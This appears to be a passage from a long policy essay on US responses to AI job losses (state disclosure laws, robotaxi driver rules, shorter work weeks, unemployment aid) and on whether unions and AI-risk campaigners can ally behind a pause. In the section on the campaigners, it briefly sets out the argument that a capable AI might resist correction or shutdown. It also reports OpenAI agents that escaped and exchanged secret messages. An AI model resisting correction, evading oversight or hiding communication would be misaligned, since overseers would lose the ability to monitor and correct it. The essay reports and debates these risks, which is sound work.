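| SB 947 (California) | A person checks automated decisions to discipline or dismiss | Signed; takes effect July 2027 |
| SB 951 (California) | Layoff notices disclose when AI is a main cause | Signed; takes effect July 2027 |
| Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut) | Employers disclose AI's role in hiring and in layoffs | In force since October 2026 |

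Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) to find out how many jobs AI is eliminating. The Labor Department would publish the companies' reports. Warner argued in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) that "good policy starts with good data." The bill went to the Senate labor committee, which Gioino expects Sanders to chair. As chair, Sanders would be well placed to advance the bill if Hawley and Warner reintroduced it.

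New York has tried something similar, with poor results. In 2025 the state began asking employers to disclose whether AI was a reason for a large layoff. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported that no employer had cited it. New York has about 6% of the country's jobs, so its proportional share of the 142,393 cuts that employers nationwide blamed on AI this year would be roughly 8,500. Many of those cuts may have been too small to require a notice, but it is hard to believe that all of them were. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." The federal bill could have the same problem.

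New York's legislature then passed a bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. The bill's supporters were still asking the governor to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

California has gone furthest. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, SB 951 and two limits on surveillance, Xinhua reported in *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One limit generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and the other restricts tools that infer workers' emotions. These laws meet several of the AFL-CIO's demands. In 2025, Newsom had vetoed a broader version of SB 947 that also covered hiring and promotion. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using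 even innocuous tools, according to HR Dive.

SB 947 protects workers from dismissal decisions made by software, but it doesn't stop a manager from replacing them with software. If a manager at an insurer studies the figures and decides to replace 40 clerks with a program, the law allows it because a person made the decision.

A few California laws do restrict replacing workers with AI. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes one that prevents California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and another that requires public school employees and contractors to be human. Lawyers also can't hand over core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI, according to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state could set these rules easily because it already employs many of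 the teachers and regulates the lawyers. It has no comparable rule for call-center workers.

California will also pay some employers to keep workers. Local news outlets can get a tax credit of $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters. An outlet that replaced two of its five reporters with software would lose $40,000 in credits, so the change would be less profitable. The same credit for a million jobs would cost $20 billion a year, and much of that would go to employers who had no plans to replace anyone.

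### A human driver in every robotaxi

Teamsters president Sean O'Brien wants the federal government to require a safety driver in robotaxis, Axios reported. No such federal rule exists. California's legislature passed a similar requirement for heavy driverless trucks in 2023 and 2024, but Newsom vetoed it both times. The Teamsters' California branch sued over driverless vehicles on 5 August. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) called the lawsuit "obstructionist."

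A September proposal in Minneapolis would require a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, within immediate reach of the controls. Waymo called it "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles" (Hughes, 2026, *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*). The costs support that description. At $16 an hour, monitoring a car that works 112 hours a week would cost about $93,000 a year on top of the self-driving equipment, so an ordinary taxi would usually be cheaper.

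This is the most direct protection of these measures, since a company can't eliminate the driver if the law requires one. But keeping Waymo's cars off the road could cause more injuries, since in the company's published comparisons they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, although Hughes notes that they have also blocked emergency responders and passed stopped school buses. If Waymo did operate under the rule, a driver who once ran his own car might spend his shift watching a machine for the minimum wage. He would have a job but would come close to being the "adjunct to the tool" that the UAW warns about in its constitution.

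### The 32-hour week

Fain wants a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Sanders introduced a bill to create one in March 2024. It would have lowered the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours to 32 over four years, but it never came to a vote.

Suppose a worker makes 100 parts in a 40-hour week, or 2.5 an hour. If her hours are cut by 20%, to 32, she has to make 3.125 an hour, or 25% more, to produce the same number. If her weekly pay is unchanged, her hourly pay also rises by 25%, so the wage cost of each part stays the same if she reaches that rate. If her hourly output rises by only 10%, she makes 88 parts a week and each one costs about 14% more in wages.

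American output per hour normally grows by about 2% a year, and at that rate a 25% gain takes about 11 years. Workers would also have to take the whole gain as time off, with no real increase in weekly pay. AI could shorten the wait in some jobs. The software team in the earlier example could produce 35% more in the same hours, which is more than enough for a four-day week. But a hospital ward that always needs one nurse on duty has to cover 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 nurses working 40 hours or 5.25 working 32. The shorter week would create jobs there, but the hospital would have to pay for them.

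The best-known trial took place in Britain in 2022, when 61 employers with about 2,900 workers tried a shorter week at full pay for six months. Workers reported less burnout, revenue held up, and 56 of the employers continued afterward. But the employers had volunteered, many were small firms doing office work, and average hours fell by only about four a week. The results provide little evidence of how a shorter week would work at a car plant whose owner doesn't want to take part.

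France provides a less encouraging test, because its government imposed the change. In 1982 it cut the standard week by only one hour, from 40 to 39, and most workers kept their weekly pay. The economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz later found that the affected workers were more likely to lose their jobs than similar people who already worked shorter weeks. Fain's proposal would be safest where AI has already raised output, and the UAW could bargain for it there without waiting for a law.

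### Unemployment pay and health cover

Unemployment benefits help people when contracts and laws fail to save their jobs. On 23 October, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill to extend these benefits (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). They now generally last up to 26 weeks, but under his bill they could last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reached 8.5%.

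Unemployment is 4%, so about 7.7 million more people would have to be out of work to reach that level. AI could devastate a few occupations without raising the national rate nearly that far. Wyden would also set national minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers, which could help people displaced by AI even when national unemployment is low.

If unemployment benefits replaced half of the autoworker's pay during her six months out of work, she would receive about $18,000, which would cut her first-year loss from $41,100 to about $23,000. But many states cap benefits well below half of her wage, and benefits would not cover the $8,800 a year she loses after finding a new job. Wage insurance that paid half the difference between her old and new wages would give her $4,400 a year.

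Health insurance could take most of her unemployment benefits. Most working-age Americans get insurance through a job. A laid-off worker can usually stay on her employer's plan for up to 18 months, but she has to pay the full premium, which averages about $27,000 a year for a family. Six months of coverage would cost about $13,500, nearly three-quarters of her unemployment benefits. Sanders's emphasis on guaranteed health care therefore makes sense even if AI causes only brief unemployment.

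### A minimum income and the $1,000 payment

A minimum income would also reach the 22-year-old who never got a job. But paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 265 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion, or a tenth of the economy, before any savings from other programs. In a trial partly funded by Sam Altman, researchers gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, so the money did not make most of them stop working. The trial can't show what would happen if everyone received the money and taxes rose to pay for it.

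Sanders's June plan to pay Americans $1,000 a year from a public AI fund is much smaller. The median full-time worker earned roughly $63,000 in 2025, so the payment equals about four days' pay. Employees typically pay $185 a month toward the premium for single health coverage, according to a benchmark cited by WGA, so $1,000 would cover their share for less than six months.

Paying everyone $1,000 would cost about $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the fund's estimated $7 trillion. A 5% return is reasonable over the long run, but many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares. The same $340 billion could give 5 million displaced workers $68,000 each, more than a typical annual wage. If 97 million people lost their jobs, as Sanders's staff predicted, each would get only about $3,500.

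The plan is more like a dividend than a safety net. Alaska has paid its residents a similar dividend from oil money since 1982, including $1,000 in 2025, and Alaskans don't expect it to replace a job. But the plan does share the wealth automatically, which Sanders also wants.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) proposes a federal trust fund focused on workers, jobseekers and communities affected by economic change, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. The fund would support training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net, according to the endorsements collected in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) found that many of the recent bills in Congress focus on training. Trade Adjustment Assistance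 is a reason for caution about training, so income support may matter more.

Any of these programs would work better if workers didn't have to prove that AI took their jobs. New York's empty checkboxes suggest that employers wouldn't help them prove it, and a clerk needs the same help whether she lost her job to software, a merger or a recession.

### Winning protections while building continues

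Weingarten and O'Brien both endorsed Kelly's bill, which doesn't require a pause. Letting the AI industry grow would provide more money to tax.

California is the best evidence that workers can win something this way. Merchant quotes a supporter of the new laws who said business groups had spent millions of dollars fighting them. The unions won anyway, in the state where the leading AI companies are based. That counts against Sanders's view that the industry's money explains why politicians don't act.

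But their gains will cost most employers little. Newsom vetoed a bill requiring public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that would affect their workers. He also vetoed protection for nurses who challenge unsafe AI. None of the four laws he signed on 30 September provides any money for displaced workers.

Sanders replies that nothing has made Congress act, and Congress's record supports him. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed ten bills on AI and employment in August, none of which had become law. Only two had passed either chamber, and both would help small businesses learn about or use AI.

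Congress can move quickly when job losses are sudden and visible. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed workplaces, it added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people. It did this within weeks, without first halting an industry. If AI caused mass layoffs, Congress might do something similar. But the harm found so far is mostly in hiring, and workers could get less help if jobs disappear slowly than if they disappear suddenly.

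The Hawley–Warner bill would be a good first test of the new Congress because it has sponsors from both parties and would cost little. Its failure would strengthen Sanders's complaint about Congress, but would also make a moratorium seem even less likely to pass.

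## Can unions and AI-risk campaigners act together?

Sanders and the unions don't have the votes in Congress for a moratorium or for most of their worker protections, so they need allies. AI-risk campaigners are the obvious candidates, as many of them wanted a pause years before Sanders did.

In 2026, some unions and AI-risk groups signed the same statements, and their leaders appeared on the same stage. But they have not united behind a bill to pause AI, and they have hardly begun to pool their votes and money in elections.

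### Why the campaigners want a pause

On 21 March 2026, four days before Sanders introduced his moratorium bill, about 200 people joined the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco. Kai Williams, who attended for Understanding AI, described it as the largest AI safety protest in US history. Earlier ones had drawn about 25 people. Outside Anthropic's headquarters, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said he had watched humanity sleepwalk toward suicide for 15 years. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also spoke.

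AI-risk campaigners argue, roughly, that engineers can't yet reliably check what goals a model has learned, because they train it by rewarding behavior that looks right rather than writing its goals into it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computers, and harder to reach if the system is switched off. In their view, a capable system might therefore resist correction even though nobody designed it to. People can still correct today's systems, but if they built one that could outwit them, they might not get a chance to fix the mistake.

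Critics doubt several of these steps. Existing models mostly do what people ask, and a system that is very good at mathematics or programming need not have lasting goals of its own. The campaigners can now point to the escaped OpenAI agents, which exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. But OpenAI discovered that breach, whereas the campaigners mainly fear a system that nobody could stop.

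They can want a pause without being certain of any of this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, the low end of Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, and a year spent on safety research would cut it to 9%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average. A pause would also delay AI's benefits. About 60 million people die each year, and if medicine developed with AI would have saved a tenth of them, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. On these numbers, a pause would save lives on average if it lowered the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points.

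Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, though, and a pause could raise it if a less careful country took the lead as a result. This is one reason many campaigners want every leading company to stop together.

Michaël Trazzi, the protest's main organizer, has tried to secure a pause through a conditional promise. In September 2025, he and Denys Sheremet held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks, asking Google to commit to stop releasing models if every other company agreed to stop too. They ended the strike for health reasons without winning the commitment. Four months later, a journalist at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause that all the other companies joined, and he said, "I think so."

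If five companies each promise to stop when the other four do, the first four to sign lose nothing, because they can keep working until the fifth signs. Unions do something similar when workers pledge to strike only if most of their colleagues do. This condition makes the promise easy to make, but it may also mean the promise achieves little, because a single company that refuses, perhaps in China, releases all the others. Trazzi also left out the details of how a pause would work, and Williams thinks this helped him attract a larger crowd.

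### How they received Sanders's bill

Several people at the protest were excited that "we have Bernie on our side," but they were less united about the bill he introduced that week. One commenter on an online forum used by many AI-risk campaigners thought the bill was tiny compared with the danger, but was glad to see a national politician propose giving up some economic growth to lower the risk of extinction. The commenter had feared that the left would dismiss extinction as science fiction while the right did nothing to prevent it.

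The same person worried that the issue would divide the parties, as Nat Purser did in Asterisk. AI-risk campaigners have a particular reason to worry, because if only one party will restrain dangerous AI, the restraint lasts until that party loses an election. Building superintelligence even once might be a catastrophe.

Campaigners also had reason to doubt that the bill's sponsors wanted the same thing. At the launch, a reporter asked whether a moratorium would help China. Sanders gave his usual answer, that the two governments should cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. Ocasio-Cortez said the country could go on developing the technology once the companies supplied their own energy and paid for their own infrastructure. Those conditions would satisfy someone worried about her electricity bill, but they would not make a superintelligence any safer.

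### Where the two groups disagree

Williams thought Sanders was trying to unite AI-risk campaigners, unions, parents and opponents of local data centers. He doubted it would work, because the groups disagree about what the threat is, how capable AI will become and what to do about it.

Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labor, told Williams that many people in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance. To them, the danger comes from employers, who use AI to replace people, monitor them and make their work worse. He said Sanders's comments about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left."

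Some people on the left also think the companies exaggerate what AI can do, and that talk of extinction is part of the advertising. This disagreement matters more to the campaigners than to the unions. If AI is much less capable than the companies say, there is little reason to fear losing control of it soon. But a call-center worker can still lose her job to bad software if her manager believes the companies' claims. Mills Rodrigo (2026) notes in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that employers already use AI to justify cutting labor costs, whether or not it can replace the workers. A union can therefore want limits on AI at work without deciding who is right about its future.

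The irritation is mutual. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, went to a British protest in February organized by the campaign group Pause AI and a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. He found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and disliked and didn't want to support the general hostility to big technology companies.

Merchant's remark about the labor left describes some activists better than it does the leaders who stood with Sanders in April. AFT president Randi Weingarten has said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction," according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. Her statement is weak evidence of what the AFT's members think, however.

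Merchant also doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO could say clearly what she wanted from AI policy. This was too harsh, since the federation had published a detailed list of demands the previous October. But he was right that it has no single, simple aim comparable to a pause. A union could win several of the federation's demands without slowing AI at all.

People fighting a local data center may be harder to keep in an alliance than unions or AI-risk campaigners. Water was the most common complaint in press accounts of local opposition, and Williams agrees with the AI safety advocates who consider that complaint greatly exaggerated. He also cites a Wired report that many factories making servers and electrical gear for data centers face almost no opposition. One of his readers suggested this is because factories bring jobs.

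### A shared platform

Unions and AI-risk groups have agreed on more in writing than Williams's account suggests. In March, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. Its signers want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and controllable. They also oppose designing systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist being shut down.

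Its endorsers include Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence, and three labor organizations: the AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the main labor federation. The labor groups have therefore endorsed at least a conditional ban on superintelligence, which is what the campaigners fear most.

Workers get less from the declaration. One of its 33 principles is that prosperity from AI should be shared broadly, and another is that decisions about AI transforming work require democratic support. None of the principles mentions unions, bargaining or notice of layoffs.

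By contrast, the unions' own statement, the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), doesn't mention superintelligence or ask for a pause. The AFL-CIO, the AFT, the Communications Workers, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and other unions signed the letter. The signers ask Congress for basic protections that states can exceed. Two groups that work on AI safety, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also signed, and the Future of Life Institute had added its name by 7 May.

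Each side has signed the other's document. That is a real step, but it doesn't commit either side to much. A union can endorse 33 principles without spending money on any of them, and a safety group that signs a letter about workers has not promised to lobby for them when its own bill is at risk of failing.

The Future of Life Institute brought many of these people together on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, an invitation-only event in Washington. Sanders, Weingarten, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA spoke. So did Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and two conservative Republicans, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Representative Chip Roy of Texas. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported that the program also attracted religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to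 chatbots.

Sanders and Bannon made much the same complaint about power. Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and attacked the industry's spending on elections. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs," according to Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026). Curi found that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those safeguards should be.

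Sanders and Bannon disagreed most about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from every part of the American AI industry before regulating AI at home. Their positions on chips are closer, because Sanders's moratorium bill would also stop exports of AI hardware to China. But Sanders would lift the export ban if China adopted comparable laws, and Bannon showed no interest in such a deal.

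### The objection from the left

The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and the union leaders of "politically legitimizing the fascist right." It objected to Blackburn's pledge to deport immigrants and to the presence of Amy Kremer, whose earlier organization held the rally near the White House before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. It also pointed out that the organizer, the Future of Life Institute, had taken money from the kind of people its speakers denounced as oligarchs. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave about $665 million in 2021.

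The site is hostile to union leaders in general, so its criticism doesn't show that many members objected. The money is a poor argument against the event, since Musk now runs an AI company that the institute's proposals would restrain. The point about immigration is more serious, because many union members are immigrants, and a member who fears deportation may reasonably ask what her union gains by appearing with Blackburn.

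One reason to act together is to win Republican votes, which any bill needs to pass the Senate. Unions have often worked with politicians on one issue while opposing them on others. The case for acting together would be stronger if the assembly had produced a bill that both sides supported, but the speakers shared a complaint and proposed different remedies.

The assembly launched a coalition of more than 50 organizations, which planned to lobby state legislatures in January. It also launched a "freeze AI" campaign, with a national walkout planned for 20 October. Unions know how to organize walkouts, but most of their contracts forbid strikes during their term, so a leader who called members out that day might have exposed the union to a lawsuit.

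Data centers were another awkward issue for unions and campaigners. Kremer's group, Humans First, was running a 35-stop bus tour called the Data Center Revolt, while Shuler's federation had resolved three months earlier that union members should build data centers.

### A shared bill

The week after the assembly, Sanders and Casar introduced the superintelligence bill. According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren had already backed a pause on advanced AI, the day after the assembly.

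Some of the bill's first endorsers work for the companies it would restrain. Cappelletti quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong." Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Cappelletti didn't name any union among the supporters, and no union seems to have endorsed the bill since.

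Even some safety groups held back from supporting the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI had endorsed the declaration in March, including its call for a prohibition. In September, its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the bill's sponsors deserved credit but that he wanted "a more measured approach." The declaration's prohibition would end if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported it, whereas the bill's ban is permanent and comes with prison terms. An organization can consistently support the declaration but not the bill, so signatures on the declaration are a poor guide to support for the bill.

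The bills divide the allies. The nurses' union and the professors' association endorsed the bill that restricts buildings, but the campaigners mainly fear the AI models.

The September bill seems easier for the AFL-CIO to accept because it would stop the development of advanced models but let electricians keep building data centers. Companies might order fewer data centers, though, if they could not train better models. The federation would also be using its influence to support a bill that doesn't give its members notice, bargaining rights or income if they lose their jobs. The campaigners could address this by asking Sanders and Casar to add worker protections, or by lobbying for a separate bill that contains them.

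Unions and safety groups have worked together on less ambitious laws. SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SEIU joined consumer and civil society groups in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, which opposes a House bill that would stop states from regulating AI. Both movements have a practical reason to defend state laws. Unions have new workplace protections in California, and safety advocates have a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, which Newsom in September ordered officials to implement faster.

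Unions and safety groups can defend state laws together more easily than they can write a federal one, because they don't have to agree on what the laws should contain. A union can defend its limit on automated dismissals, and a safety group its inspections, by opposing the same bill in Congress.

Child safety might be the easiest subject for a new federal law. The AFT wants to keep companion chatbots away from children under 16, several speakers at the San Francisco protest talked about teenagers and suicide, and Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri call child safety the most immediate priority. Such a law could pass with support from all of them. It would give people who distrust one another some practice at passing a law together, though it would not pause AI or save jobs.

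### What the polls measure

The public is uneasy about AI, though support for a particular remedy depends a lot on the question asked. Williams cites an NBC survey in which 26% of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46% a negative one. Someone with a negative impression may still oppose a ban.

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. They preferred human control to speed by about eight to one. The institute campaigns for these positions, and its method probably raised support for them, because voters who would prefer licensing or inspections had to pick the statement closer to their view. The survey asked about a prohibition that could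 end, so some of the 69% may not support Sanders's permanent ban.

The Data for Progress poll that Sanders cited in June was closer to his first bill because its question was about a national moratorium. The Fox News poll found even more opposition to nearby data centers, but that question was mostly about local construction.

In a poll by the Associated Press, the research center NORC and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase. This growing concern helps the moratorium more than the superintelligence bill. Environmental damage is not the main concern of either the unions or the AI-risk campaigners.

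None of the published results seems to show union households' views on a pause separately. A typical national poll would include too few of them to measure their views precisely. If 150 of about 1,000 respondents live in union households, the margin of error for that group is about 8 percentage points, so a result of 55% could mean that actual support is anywhere from 47% to 63%. The AFL-CIO could find out by polling its own members. Its May poll showed that workers want limits on AI at work, but people who want those limits could either support or oppose a pause.

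### Votes and money

Each movement has something the other lacks. The AFL-CIO's unions have millions of members and have offices and elected leaders across the country, while the largest AI safety protest drew 200 people. The AI-risk campaigners have prominent scientists, some wealthy donors, and Republican allies who would not normally attend an event with Shuler.

In the 2026 primaries, however, some of the campaigners' money supported opponents of the Sanders wing of the Democratic Party. In North Carolina, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee. Foushee's backers included a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) led by Brad Carson, the advocate of AI safeguards. Foushee won narrowly in March. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat against Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of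 staff to Ocasio-Cortez.

An alliance is still possible despite these contests, because Foushee and Wiener are Democrats who might vote for many of the same AI laws as their rivals. But an AI-risk donor chooses candidates by their positions on AI safety, while Sanders also cares about health care, wages and foreign policy. They will often back different candidates unless one of them gives AI much more or much less weight than the other issues.

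The November elections gave both movements a more favorable Congress. Democrats won the House and the Senate and will take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI safety groups did well and industry groups did poorly, although AI did not seem to decide many races outside local contests and ballot measures. Senators now have less reason to fear the industry's money than they did in 2025.

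Sanders chaired the Senate labor committee from 2023 to 2025 and will probably chair it again. He could then ask a nurse, a laid-off programmer and an OpenAI safety researcher to testify at the same hearing, though the committee would not control his pause bills.

A pause would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and two-thirds of each chamber if Trump vetoed it. Mike Johnson, the outgoing Republican Speaker of the House, also opposes a pause, and told CNN in September that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. He accepted some guardrails but wanted the companies to oversee safety themselves.

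The allies may find it harder to combine their aims because they need Republican votes. Suppose a bill to restrict superintelligence had the support of 50 Democrats and 10 Republicans, just enough to reach a vote. If the sponsors added a duty to bargain with unions over AI, the bill would please more organizations, but it might gain no Democrats and lose all 10 Republicans, since a conservative who fears superintelligence can still dislike unions.

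Unions and safety groups could avoid this problem by lobbying together for two separate bills. But the group whose bill passed first would then have to keep spending money and favors on the other group's bill. Unions would have particular reason to worry, because safety bills have attracted Republican support more easily than bills that strengthen collective bargaining.

Labor would also have to settle more of its disagreements first. Mills Rodrigo wrote on 7 December that many unions see reasons to back the AI industry, and the construction unions have joined companies such as OpenAI to fight data center moratoriums. An alliance with the AI-risk campaigners might therefore begin with a few unions, such as those representing nurses, teachers and actors, while the AFL-CIO stays neutral.

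The 2028 presidential race could show whether an alliance between unions and AI-risk campaigners has any power. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives want potential Democratic candidates to take up the ban, and that Sanders said they have "got to start talking about it now." Most of the likely candidates avoided the subject when Axios asked them in August. They would find the question harder to avoid if a union's endorsement depended on their answer, but no large union has yet said it will make a pause a condition of its support.
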